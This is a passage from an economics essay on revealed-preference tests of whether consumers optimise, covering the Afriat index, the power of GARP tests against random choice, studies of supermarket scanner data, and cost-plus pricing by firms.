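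He also noted that actual spending was higher than the minimum in every year, which he thought was "as it should be" if the optimising model made sense. This isn't evidence for the model, because actual spending can't be below the minimum, whatever people buy, even at random, and whatever utility function is used. The bundle people bought is itself one way of being as well off as they were, so the cheapest way can't cost more.

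### Why the waste is usually small

Suppose a shopper's utility is the number of loaves of bread she buys multiplied by the number of bags of coffee, so her best choice is to spend half her money on each. If she spends a share s on bread instead, her efficiency is 2√(s(1 − s)).

| Share spent on bread | Waste | Extra bread compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.5% | 10% |
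| 60% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 65% | 4.6% | 30% |
| 70% | 8.3% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |

At the ideal split, the last dollar spent on bread does her as much good as the last dollar spent on coffee. Moving one dollar from coffee to bread therefore makes her almost no worse off, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the ideal split. Any bread share between about 34 and 66 per cent meets Varian's 5 per cent standard.

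When utility functions are smooth, choices slightly away from the optimum usually waste little, so low waste is weak evidence that someone chose carefully. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that mistakes that cause each person only a small loss may have much larger effects on prices and employment across the economy.

De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, propose a measure that does not shrink so quickly near the optimum. They compare the rate at which a consumer is willing to swap two goods with the rate that prices offer. When the shopper spends 60 per cent on bread, another dollar of bread is worth only two-thirds as much to her as another dollar of coffee. By this measure she is a third away from optimising, although she wastes only 2 per cent of her money. They prove that the fraction lost on the Afriat index never exceeds their own measure, so a consumer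 who is close to optimal by their measure must also be close by Afriat's, but the reverse need not hold.

The choice of measure affects who looks more rational. De Clippel and Rozen applied both measures to data from an experiment in which 1,182 adults each made 25 investment choices. For 15 per cent of all pairs of people, the measures differed on which person was closer to optimising.

### Whether the Afriat index measures waste

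Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that many papers are mistaken to describe someone with an Afriat index of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of her income. Waste means she could have reached the same goal with less money, but if her choices contradict each other, no utility function fits them, and it is unclear what her goal was.

If the rice-and-beans shopper's goal was to own the bundles she bought, she could have saved $5.50 of her $20 by buying each bundle at the other month's prices. That is 27.5 per cent, not the 20 per cent implied by her index of 0.8. Echenique's own example also has an index of 0.8, but the saving is 35 per cent.

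Polisson and Quah defend the index by interpreting it more carefully. When it is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the shopper could not have saved materially more than 20 per cent on any purchase and been as well off. Under any ordinary utility function, she could have saved 20 per cent, or very nearly that, on at least one purchase. For the rice-and-beans shopper, there is a utility function under which the January purchase was optimal and all the waste was in February, so she wasted about $2 of the $20 she spent over the two months, or 10 per cent. Echenique accepts this reading and recommends that other economists adopt it, but complains that few do.

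On this reading, the shopper may want different things at different times. Polisson and Quah give the example of someone who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. She could have saved money by buying the larger bundle when prices were low, but she still passes GARP. Polisson and Quah think she should, because the second purchase may have been for a holiday.

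Echenique also objects to ranking people by the index. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes, spending 90 per cent of their money on the first of two goods under one set and 90 per cent on the second under the other. Alice uses the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst contradiction and not on how often it occurs. The Houtman-Maks count separates them, since nine of Alice's ten purchases are consistent with each other but only five of Bob's are. So do Varian's separate indices, which fall short of 1 by an average of 4 per cent for Alice and 10 per cent for Bob.

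In another of his examples, with four goods, moving a shopper's two sets of tastes further apart raises her index from 0.42 to 0.5. Echenique says that the problem carries over to Varian's index and the money pump. The four-good example is less convincing, because she buys only the first two goods with one set of tastes and only the last two with the other, so the two sets have nothing in common before or after the change. Whether they have moved "further apart" depends on how one measures the distance between them, which he admits is an arbitrary choice.

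### Where to draw the line

A cut-off of 0.95 has no more obvious meaning than a score of 0.8. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, report that economists have not agreed on a cut-off. Most use 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Choi and colleagues chose 0.90 for an experiment in 2007 because most random choices from their budgets scored lower, but that reason applies only to those budgets.

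Cherchye and colleagues calculate a separate cut-off for each consumer's Afriat index. They keep a consumer's budgets fixed but shuffle the proportions in which she bought the goods, so that January's mix of rice and beans might go with February's prices and spending. If she paid no attention to prices, every shuffled list was as likely as the real one. They then count how many shuffled lists have an Afriat index at least as high as hers. In their illustration, a consumer with nine purchases scores 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orderings, 2.49 per cent score at least as high, so they can reject random choice at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

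This brings back the kind of significance test that Varian wanted to avoid, but with the burden of proof reversed. Varian started from optimisation and asked whether departures from it were large enough to matter, whereas Cherchye and colleagues treat a consumer as random until her purchases show otherwise. They acknowledge that their test can't distinguish some optimal consumers from random buyers. Someone who always takes two sugars with each coffee, whatever they cost, may be choosing optimally, but shuffling her proportions changes nothing.

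Comparing people's Afriat indices with Varian's standard and testing their choices against random choice can lead to very different conclusions about the same people. Cherchye and colleagues applied their test to the grocery purchases of 494 American households. The households' average Afriat index was 0.95, exactly Varian's standard, but the test could reject random choice at the 5 per cent level for only 30 per cent of them.

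## How often random choices pass the test

A high Afriat index is good evidence of optimisation only if careless shoppers facing the same prices and budgets would usually score lower. The power of a test is the chance that it rejects optimisation when people choose in some other way, and a revealed-preference test can have no power.

### Budgets that do not cross

Suppose rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and a shopper spends $10. A year later rice costs $2.10, beans still cost $1, and she spends $11. Anything she could have bought in the first year would now cost at most $10.50, so she can still afford it. Her second purchase may therefore show that she prefers it to the first, but her first purchase can't show the reverse, because she couldn't have afforded the second bundle then. Violating GARP would require both, so she satisfies it even if she chooses at random.

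On a graph with rice on one axis and beans on the other, the bundles that use up a budget form a straight line. Her two lines never cross, which happens whenever total spending grows by a larger percentage than the price of any single good. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) note in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that annual data make a weak test because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. For the same reason, the perfect GARP score of Varian's American consumption data is weak evidence about American consumers.

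Famulari (1995) dealt with the problem by comparing only purchases with similar total spending. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001), in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, used expansion paths, which are estimates of how purchases at given prices change with total spending. An economist can use them to estimate what people would have bought with slightly more or less money, and choose budgets that cross. The test then relies partly on estimated purchases, so errors in the estimates can affect its result.

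### Becker's random consumer

To measure the test's power, economists have to say how people would choose if they were not optimising. Most use Gary Becker's 1962 model, in which a consumer picks a point on her budget line at random, with every point equally likely. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, compares this to throwing a dart at the line.

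Becker wanted to show that demand can fall as price rises even if nobody is rational. A consumer who picks a point uniformly at random on her budget line spends on average half her money on each of two goods. If her income is I and a good's price is p, she buys on average I/(2p) of it, which falls as p rises.

Peck simulated 43 such shoppers with $100 each. They bought an average of 42.6 units when the good cost $1, 22.7 at $2 and 14.5 at $4. Although the average fell as the price rose, eight of the 14 shoppers whose choices Peck lists bought more at a higher price at least once.

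*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) gives a short proof that average demand can look optimal even if random choices are not spread evenly along the budget line. If random shoppers with income I spend an average share a of it on a good with price p, their average purchase is aI/p, however widely the individual shares vary. Provided that a does not change with prices or income, someone with a Cobb-Douglas utility function would buy exactly this amount. A test on national totals therefore could not distinguish the random shoppers from a single optimiser, even if the budget lines crossed every year.

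Peck concludes that economists mostly care about averages, and that rationality is a convenient way to predict them. That is reasonable for someone forecasting demand, but it means the forecasts can succeed whether or not people optimise. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker's argument had not got rid of rationality, because it still assumed that consumers take prices as given.

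### Measuring power

In 1987 Stephen Bronars used Becker's consumer, who chooses at random, to measure the power of the GARP test. He kept the real budgets, had a computer choose at random from each one many times, and counted how often the choices violated GARP.

With only two purchases, we can calculate the power by hand. The rice-and-beans shopper from earlier had $10 each month. Rice cost $2 and beans $1 in January, and the prices swapped in February. She contradicts herself only if she spends more than two-thirds of her money on rice in January and more than two-thirds on beans in February, so that she favours the more expensive food each month. A random shopper does each of these one time in three, so she fails the test one time in nine, which is a power of 11 per cent. If she had $14 to spend in February, the power would be 9 per cent. With $18 it would be 3 per cent, and with $20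 or more it would be zero.

More purchases raise the power quickly if the budgets keep crossing. If January's and February's price lists alternate for ten months, a random shopper has a 75 per cent chance of failing, because she fails when she favours the more expensive food in at least one of the five months with each list. The power is harder to work out when all the budgets differ, because comparisons that share a purchase are not independent. Aizcorbe (1991), in *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, gives simple formulas for a minimum. In the ten-month example, counting only the five separate pairs of months gives a minimum power of 45 per cent.

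Andreoni and colleagues applied Bronars' method to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner at varying rates of exchange. In the other, they chose between gambles in which a larger prize meant a smaller chance of winning. Random choosers would have violated GARP 75 per cent of the time in the first experiment, where 9 per cent of participants violated it, and 91 per cent of the time in the second, where 44 per cent did.

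Allowing small mistakes also makes the test easier for random choosers to pass. Only 59 per cent of them had an Afriat index below 0.95 in the first experiment, and 80 per cent in the second. Varian's idea of nearly optimising behaviour therefore reduces the test's power somewhat, and anyone who relaxes the standard for real people should recalculate how often random choosers would pass.

How often random choices pass also depends on how they are generated. Bronars used two other versions, one with random spending shares that average an equal split between the goods, and one with shares centred on what people actually bought. With these, the power of the first experiment falls to 59 and 44 per cent respectively.

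Andreoni and colleagues object that Becker's random consumer does not reflect how people choose. Budget lines may cross far from the choices people make, and then the test would miss real inconsistency even though random choices would often fail it. They prefer to build artificial participants by drawing, for each budget, from the choices that real participants made. In one of their two-budget examples, random choosers fail about 12 per cent of the time. The artificial participants fail 25 per cent of the time if the real choices lie near the crossing and never if they lie far from it.

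Mixing different participants' choices can create simulated people who are inconsistent and resemble nobody in the experiment, for example if half the participants always favour rice and the other half always favour beans. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also tried drawing mostly from participants whose other choices were similar, although there is no clear rule for how similar they should be.

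Researchers have nevertheless kept using Becker's consumer. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, survey six experiments that use it as the alternative to utility maximisation. They argue that the as-if defence of utility models is weak and has badly influenced the design of experiments.

To measure how close someone who passed came to failing, Andreoni and colleagues propose enlarging the budgets until a contradiction appears, which is roughly the Afriat index in reverse. The bread-and-coffee shopper spent $24 in each of two weeks, and the bundle from the cheap week would have cost $30 in the expensive one. Enlarging her budgets by 25 per cent would make her purchases contradictory, so she passed by a wide margin.

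In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) assess the test without using a random consumer as a benchmark. They compare a shopper who passes on ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. If purchases change smoothly with prices and income, enough observations will show a shopper's whole pattern of demand, and the test will then detect anyone who is far from optimising. They calculate a sufficient number of observations, which rises steeply with the number of goods and depends on how sharply the shopper can react to prices, something an economist seldom knows. They describe their results as mainly theoretical for this reason.

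### Selten's area

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, argued in 1991 that a theory deserves little credit for being right if it rules out almost nothing. He measured how much a theory allows by its area, the share of all possible outcomes that are consistent with it. For a shopper, the possible outcomes are all the ways of spending her budgets, and the area is the fraction of them that satisfy GARP. This fraction equals one minus the power calculated by Bronars' main method, so it is 8/9 in the two-month rice-and-beans example.

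*How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* (Beatty and Crawford, 2010) uses Selten's measure of predictive success, which subtracts the area from the proportion of people who pass. A score near 1 means nearly everyone passes a test that random choosers nearly always fail. A score of 0 means people do no better than random choosers, and a negative score means they do worse. If 95 per cent of shoppers passed the two-month test, the score would be only 0.06. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large panel of Spanish households and concluded that it can "radically" change one's view of how well the theory performs.

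By this measure, the experiment on dividing money scores 0.66 and the experiment on gambles scores 0.47. If we count everyone with an Afriat index of at least 0.95 as passing, the scores become 0.57 and 0.66. Optimisation then appears to describe the gambles better, although far more people in that experiment made inconsistent choices. Researchers who use Selten's correction must therefore still decide which inconsistencies to tolerate.

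### Why extra goods make the test easier

Crawford and Tian show that the test usually becomes easier to pass as the number of goods increases. In their example of two crossing budgets for two goods, 40/49 of all possible pairs of choices, or about 82 per cent, satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises the figure to about 95 per cent.

To see why, suppose the rice-and-beans shop sells more foods. In January half the foods cost $2 a kilo and the other half cost $1, and in February the prices swap. The shopper has $10 each month, and she still contradicts herself only if she spends more than two-thirds of her money on the expensive half in both months. Assume she divides her money at random, with every possible division equally likely.

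| Number of foods | Chance that she spends over two-thirds on the dear half in one month | Chance that she passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 26% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 99.6% |

A random division of spending between two foods is often lopsided. With twenty foods, the shopper's spending on the more expensive half is the sum of ten random amounts, which tend to even out. Crawford and Tian compare this to flipping coins, where a long run rarely produces two-thirds heads.

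Their proof extends this to any number of purchases. Suppose a chain of revealed preferences leads from purchase A to purchase B and back to A. At each step, every good has a price ratio, which is its price at the first purchase divided by its price at the second, with both prices measured as fractions of total spending. In the example these ratios are 2 for half the foods and ½ for the others, so they average 1.25. Crawford and Tian prove that if relative prices changed at all, the product of the averages for all the steps in a loop is greater than 1. At least one step therefore has an average above 1, which means the goods were on the whole more expensive at that step's first purchase.

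That step exists only if the shopper could have afforded the second bundle at the first purchase. She must therefore have shifted her spending towards the goods that were cheaper then, by enough to bring the average cost back down to 1. Spending divided at random among many goods is very unlikely to shift that far, and the chance shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. Adding goods does not create more possible loops, because their number depends only on the number of purchases. So the chance of at least one loop falls towards zero, and the share of random choices that pass rises towards one.

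The proof assumes that the ratio between any two prices stays below a fixed limit and that relative prices keep varying as the economist adds goods. It describes what happens as the number of goods grows large, so adding a particular good can still make the test harder to pass.

### Simulations with shopping data

Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers to find out how many goods it takes before random choices usually pass the test. They based the spread of prices on the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households between 1993 and 1995. With ten purchases, over 90 per cent of random choices passed once there were nine goods. With 24 goods, 99.96 per cent passed. Adding purchases made the test only slightly harder to pass. With fifty purchases and 20 goods, 95 per cent of random choices still passed.

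These figures probably exaggerate the problem for real groceries. The simulations draw new prices for every purchase, so a typical good's price, relative to the budget, differs by a factor of about 2.6 between two shopping trips. Few grocery prices change that much. When Crawford and Tian halved the spread of prices (on a logarithmic scale) in simulations of 25 purchases, the number of goods needed for 90 per cent of random choices to pass rose from 14 to 42.

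People also concentrate their spending on some of the goods available. The American grocery records used by Cherchye and colleagues covered 430 goods, yet 84 per cent of the households violated GARP at least slightly. A simulated shopper who divides her money evenly at random is a poor guide to how often a careless real shopper would pass.

An economist can regain power by assuming that the goods fall into several weakly separable groups, such as food and cleaning products. A shopper's choices must then satisfy GARP within each group as well as overall. For the 24 goods and ten purchases, three groups of eight reduced the share of random choices that passed to at most 73 per cent, and six groups of four reduced it to at most 7 per cent. Under the stricter assumption that the shopper's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each group, the shares were 66 per cent and 0.5 per cent. However,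 a shopper who fails may still be optimising but not think of the goods in those groups.

### Designing budgets for an experiment

Experimenters can set the budgets themselves, so they can choose ones that cross. Most have used two goods, but some recent experiments use more, to make the choices harder. Crawford and Tian point out that adding goods may make the test easier to pass.

They checked two designs. Choi and colleagues (2014) fixed all the budgets in advance, randomly drawing the maximum amount of each good a participant could buy and discarding budgets that were too small. With 25 of these budgets and 20 goods, 60 per cent of random choices passed, compared with 99 per cent for budgets based on the Denver prices.

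The other design sets each new budget so that the participant can just afford the bundle she chose last time, which guarantees that the new budget line passes through that bundle. In the simulations, this design did worse than the ordinary budgets. With 20 budgets and 10 goods, 97 per cent of random choices passed, against 77 per cent for the ordinary budgets. If one price list has extreme relative prices, the next budget may have to be very large or very small to keep the old bundle just affordable, and then it hardly crosses the others. Crawford and Tian recommend the design only where prices vary little or the experimenter orders the budgets carefully.

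### Reshuffling a person's own purchases

The permutation test of Cherchye and colleagues shuffles the mixes of goods that a consumer bought among her budgets, so there is no need to invent a random consumer. At the 5 per cent level, someone who ignores prices has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing as an optimiser, however few purchases she made. Fifty purchases have more than 10<sup>64</sup> possible orderings, so for long lists the test uses a random sample of 10,000.

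The mixes are proportions of quantities, such as two kilos of rice to one of beans, whereas Becker and Bronars randomised shares of spending. This choice affects which optimisers the test can detect. A shopper who always spends half her money on bread and half on coffee fits a utility function perfectly, but shuffling her spending shares would change nothing, so the test could not tell her from a random shopper. The quantity version can detect her because her mix of quantities changes with prices, but it cannot detect someone who always takes two sugars with each coffee, whom the spending-share version could detect.

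The method of randomising also affects how much extra goods weaken the test. In the shop with two price lists, someone who buys equal quantities of everything spends two-thirds of her money on the expensive half, because those foods cost twice as much. A shopper who picks her mix of quantities at random therefore goes over the two-thirds limit half the time in each month, and she fails GARP 25 per cent of the time whether there are two foods or twenty. The failure rate stays constant only because the two price lists are equally expensive overall, but the example shows that Crawford and Tian's result depends heavily on randomising spending shares.

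Cherchye and colleagues also simulated consumers who wasted no more than 1 per cent of their budgets, to see how often their test would distinguish them from random choosers. With two goods and six purchases, the test rejected random choice at the 5 per cent level for only 2 per cent of these consumers. This share rose to 63 per cent with ten purchases and 100 per cent with twenty. Adding goods also raised it, to 53 per cent with 16 goods and six purchases.

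## Evidence from purchase records and firms' accounts

Barcode scanners, at supermarket tills or in people's homes, provide the most detailed records for testing optimisation outside the laboratory. These records list what a household bought, when, and at what price, often for years. Grocery prices rise and fall while a household's food spending stays fairly steady, so its budget lines cross more often than those in annual statistics.

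### Two panels of American households

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and treated each brand as one good. They found that 396 households violated GARP, mostly by small amounts. A trader exploiting a typical inconsistency could have made a profit equal to about 6 per cent of the household's food spending, or $12.80 a month.

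Twenty-six purchases allow more than 10<sup>25</sup> loops, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at loops of two, three or four purchases. In 395 households, two purchases were enough for a contradiction, and only one other household failed, on a loop of three or four. When Cherchye and colleagues tested the same households without limiting the length of the loops, 416 failed. The median Afriat index was 0.97, and the lowest was 0.43.

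Some of these contradictions may come from errors in the price data. The store records show a coupon only when a household used it, so Echenique and colleagues had to use shelf prices. To test this explanation, they assumed that true prices differed from shelf prices by random amounts, about as variable as the coupon discounts, and that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period. They then calculated how much money a trader could appear to extract from a perfectly consistent household because of these errors alone. None of the observed contradictions was large enough to rule out price errors as the cause.

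The test gives weaker support for optimisation than it seems to, because it uses an upper limit on what errors could produce. As Echenique and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore rejects optimisation too rarely. The share of violations too large to attribute to errors reached 5 per cent only when they assumed errors a fifth as large. Cherchye and colleagues object that such tests require the economist to know or guess the size of the errors. The tests also assume the same size for every good, so the result can change if the economist measures coffee in grams instead of kilos.

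Echenique and colleagues simulated 494 households that divided their spending at random, and only three or four violated GARP, far fewer than among the real households. Selten's measure of predictive success is therefore about −0.79. But the simulated households spread their money over hundreds of brands, which makes the test very easy to pass, so we can learn little about the real households from the score.

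The second panel comes from Denver, where households scanned their groceries at home. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, used the 977 households that bought something in each of 24 months from February 1993. They sorted 11,517 products into three goods: beverages, meals and snacks. With so few goods, random choices fail GARP more often. In the data, 31 per cent of the real households passed, compared with about 10 per cent of simulated shoppers choosing at random.

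The violations were small. Removing them required disregarding revealed preferences worth at least 0.16 per cent of a household's spending on average, and 2.68 per cent for the worst household. But the average for random shoppers was only 0.45 per cent. The typical household was at least as consistent as 73 per cent of the random shoppers given the same budgets. Dean and Martin concluded that the households were only moderately more rational than random choosers.

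When Dean and Martin used 38 goods instead of three, the random shoppers did better than the households. The households' average barely changed, at 0.18 per cent, but the random shoppers' average fell to 0.01 per cent. Real households bought from only about eight of the 38 categories in a month, while the random shoppers bought a little of everything. When Dean and Martin instead gave the random shoppers spending patterns drawn from real households, the real households did better again. They were at least as consistent as about 79 per cent of the random shoppers with three goods, and a similar share with 38.

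A stricter theory can also be easier to distinguish from random choice. Cherchye and colleagues repeated their permutation test, which reshuffles a household's own mixes of goods among its budgets, this time also assuming that another dollar is always worth the same to the household. The median index of the 494 Midwestern households fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the test rejected random choice at the 5 per cent level for 39 per cent of them, up from 30 per cent, because the stricter theory rules out more of the reshuffled purchases.

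### The same people in the shop and in an experiment

If the index measures how well someone makes decisions, people who score well in one setting should tend to score well in another. Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. They selected 6,144 people who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, and recruited 1,055 of them for an experiment at a nearby store in 2021.

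Every participant faced the same 22 budgets. In each, participants divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates into cash, choosing from 11 possible divisions. They knew that only one account would count and that each had an even chance of being chosen. Putting all the tokens into the account with the better rate gave the highest average payment, while splitting them reduced the risk. The experimenters paid a randomly selected tenth of the participants according to their choices.

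| | Supermarket (24 months) | Experiment (22 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass GARP exactly | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| Average Afriat index | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average index of random choosers | 0.847 | 0.635 |
| Random choice rejected at the 5% level | 22.7% | 77.1% |

The average scores are nearly identical, but the shoppers were only about 0.1 ahead of chance in the supermarket, compared with 0.3 in the experiment. This is because random choosers score 0.847 on the supermarket budgets. The permutation test could distinguish about three-quarters of the participants from random choosers in the experiment, but fewer than a quarter of the same people in the shop.

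The two sets of scores were unrelated. The correlation between a person's rank in the shop and her rank in the experiment was −0.01, and three other indices gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. People whose choices in the experiment the test could distinguish from random ones were no more likely than the others to be distinguishable in the shop (22.5 against 23.1 per cent).

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether the type of decision explained this. A further 302 customers made the same choices about risk, divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, and split 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. The correlation between scores was 0.41 for risk and sharing, 0.31 for risk and food, and 0.25 for sharing and food. Scores were therefore somewhat consistent across tasks within an experiment, though part of this may come from habit. About a quarter of the participants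 chose near the middle of the screen in the risk task when the two prices were similar. Of these, 45 per cent also did so in the sharing task, compared with 20 per cent of the rest.

Even in the experiment, the test could distinguish only 44 per cent of participants from random choosers when they bought ham and tomatoes, compared with 86 per cent when they chose between risks. This suggests that the gap between shop and laboratory arises partly because the shoppers were buying food. Many people may cook meat and vegetables in much the same proportions whatever the prices, and the permutation test cannot distinguish them from random choosers even if they are optimising. So the 77 per cent of shoppers whom the test could not distinguish from random choosers were not necessarily shopping carelessly.

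Another difficulty is that customers' supermarket scores are only weakly correlated across years and across foods. For 938 customers with four years of records, Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.11 to 0.19 between scores from two of the years and scores from the other two. Scores for different pairs of foods, such as snacks and meat versus vegetables and fruit, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.17.

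Noise of this kind limits how strongly the score can correlate with anything else. A measure that correlates at 0.15 with a repeat of itself can't be expected to correlate at more than about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) with any other measure. But with over a thousand participants, a correlation even a quarter of that size would probably have been visible, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a result so close to zero. Whatever skill the experiment measures seems to have little to do with consistent grocery shopping.

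The supermarket and experimental scores also had different predictors. People who shopped on more days scored higher in the supermarket, by about 0.024 for every ten extra days a month. A short intelligence test did not predict supermarket scores. In the experiment, it predicted how well people avoided plainly worse options, but not their Afriat index. Participants also became more consistent during the experiment, with their average index rising from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

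### Daily purchases of single products

The studies discussed so far add up purchases over two weeks, four weeks or a month and combine products into brands or categories. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, kept every shopping day and every barcode separate. Their data cover 1,664 Danish households in 2015. The average household shopped on 129 days and bought 488 different products. The average Afriat index was 0.51. They conclude that households waste nearly half their day-to-day budgets.

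| Study | Households | Goods and periods | Pass GARP | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues | 494, US | Brands; 26 four-week periods | 20% (loops of up to four) | 0.97 |
| Cherchye and colleagues | The same 494 | 430 brands; 26 four-week periods | 16% | 0.95 |
| Dean and Martin | 977, US | 3 categories; 24 months | 31% | 0.99 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,055 shoppers, China | Meat and vegetables; 24 months | 15.5% | 0.946 |
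| Crawford and Pless | 1,664, Denmark | Single products; about 129 days | not given | 0.51 |

Crawford and Pless attribute the gap mainly to having five times as many observations per household, since extra purchases can add contradictions but never remove them. They also suggest that monthly averages hide real waste. Both explanations are plausible, but their result depends heavily on unobserved prices. A household's record contains a product's price only for the days when the household bought it, so 98 per cent of the prices are missing. Crawford and Pless replaced each missing price with a random draw from the prices at which the product had sold, calculated the index, and averaged it over 1,000 rounds.

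Suppose a household buys coffee for 40 kroner on Monday and detergent for 40 kroner on Thursday, and each product sometimes sells for 20 kroner. If a round assigns a price of 20 to detergent on Monday and to coffee on Thursday, the household appears to contradict itself, with an Afriat index of 0.5, even if both products cost 40 kroner all week. With 129 shopping days, this could happen in more than 8,000 pairs of days, and the index depends on the worst contradiction. Averaging over 1,000 rounds does not help much if most rounds contain such a pair.

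Polisson and Quah interpret an index of 0.51 as meaning that a household wasted at most 49 per cent of its spending on any one purchase. Even with correct prices, then, the index would not mean that the household wasted half its money, because its waste over the year could be far smaller.

Crawford and Pless answer the charge that their scores are noise with a survey of the same households. People who reported more stress, or more worry about money, had higher scores, even compared with people of similar income, age and family size. Crawford and Pless think worriers watch prices more closely. That may be so, but the scores could reflect bargain hunting instead of consistency. A household that buys mostly on special offer pays less than the usual price, while the prices drawn for the things it did not buy are usually higher than special-offer prices. This makes contradictions rarer.

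### What the records leave unsettled

*Averaged prices.* An economist who treats meat as one good needs one price for it, and usually gets it by averaging the prices of whatever people bought. In the supermarket data of Chen and colleagues, a household that switches from pork to beef therefore appears to face a higher price for meat, even though no shelf price has changed. The correlations hardly changed when they recalculated the scores with the same monthly price for every customer, and again with only pork and leafy vegetables. But the averaging formula can affect the scores themselves. Dean and Martin tried four standard formulas, and two gave violations about twice as costly as the other two.

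Storage can produce GARP violations in purchase records. Suppose a household stocks up on rice at a December sale. In January rice costs $1 a kilo and beans $2, but the household still has plenty of rice, so it spends $10 on five kilos of beans. By February the rice has run out, and the household spends $10 on five kilos more, although rice now costs $2 and beans $1. Each purchase would have cost $5 in the other month, so the household violates GARP with an index of 0.5, even though it only bought what it had run out of.

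Longer periods reduce the distortion from stockpiling, which is why Echenique and colleagues used four weeks. When Dean and Martin shortened their periods from a month to two weeks, hardly any household passed the revealed-preference test, and the average cost of violations tripled to 0.48 per cent. Households did about as well relative to random shoppers as before, so Dean and Martin think most of the increase came from having 48 observations per household instead of 24. Economists therefore have to choose between long periods, which may hide mistakes, and short ones, in which stockpiling can look like a mistake.

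*Changing tastes.* Echenique and colleagues looked for seasonal tastes in ice cream purchases and found none. The average money pump was 1.5 per cent between summer and winter, less than the 2.2 per cent between winter and spring. They suggest that shops may hide a change in tastes by cutting prices when demand is highest. Chen and colleagues did find a seasonal difference. Combining a shopper's spring and autumn purchases lowered her index by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when they split the same months at random. This difference is statistically clear but far too small to explain the gap between the average index and 1.

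Cherchye and colleagues imagine a household in which Ann or Bob, picked at random, does the weekly shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, and Bob always buys one of cereal and two of milk. Each has stable tastes, but the household's purchases vary at random between the two mixes, whatever the prices.

Larger households do not appear to be less consistent, even though their members may have different tastes. Dean and Martin found that households with two heads were more consistent than those with one, and Echenique and colleagues found larger violations in smaller households. The Danish and Chinese studies found no clear effect of household size. Differences in taste can still produce contradictions when they are large enough. When Dean and Martin pooled the purchases of 30 employed single people under 40 and treated them as one consumer, the cheapest way to remove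 the contradictions cost about 12 per cent of spending. The figure was 8 per cent for random choices and averaged only 0.11 per cent for the same people taken separately.

Findings also differ on which households are more consistent. Richer and better-educated households were more consistent in the Midwestern data, but Dean and Martin found no effect of education, and the effect of income disappeared once they allowed for how easily random shoppers could pass the test on each household's budgets. Part of the difference may come from the units used. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that links between consistency and traits such as income or education can change sign when waste is measured in dollars instead of percentages. A household that wastes $10 out of $500 wastes more dollars than one that wastes $6 out of $200, but a smaller share. The problem was less serious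 in experiments.

### How firms set prices

If competition removes bad decision-makers, as Friedman argued, firms' records should be a good place to look for optimisation. But Varian's tests need the price and quantity of everything a firm buys and sells, and ordinary accounts mostly give total revenue and cost. His profit test also assumes that the firm could have sold any amount at the going price. A bakery that had to cut its price to sell more bread could fail that test while earning the highest profit available to it. The cost test avoids this problem because it does not use the firm's earnings.

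The best-known evidence about pricing comes from asking firms what they do. In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published interviews with 38 businesses. Most said they worked out the average cost of a product, including overheads such as rent, and added a customary margin for profit. Few tried to estimate how much an extra sale would add to revenue and to cost, the comparison that profit maximisation requires. Hall and Hitch thought firms also kept prices steady because they expected rivals to match a price cut but not a price rise.

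Cost-plus pricing can give the same price as maximising profit. Suppose flour and labour cost a bakery $2 a loaf, rent is $50 and it sells 100 loaves. The full cost is $2.50 a loaf, and adding 20 per cent makes the price $3. If sales fall by about 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price, $3 is also the most profitable price.

The two approaches give different prices when rent changes. If rent rises to $75, the baker following the rule raises the price to $3.30, while the most profitable price is still $3, because the rent is the same however many loaves she sells. At $3.30 she sells about 75 loaves, a quarter fewer than at $3, and earns $97.67 before rent instead of $100. Her price is 10 per cent too high, but she loses only about 2 per cent of her profit before rent. After rent, her profit is $22.67 instead of $25, which is 9 per cent lower. Whether she is nearly optimising therefore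 depends on which profit one uses. The interviews are good evidence that firms did not calculate as the textbook describes, but they cannot show how much money the rule cost them.

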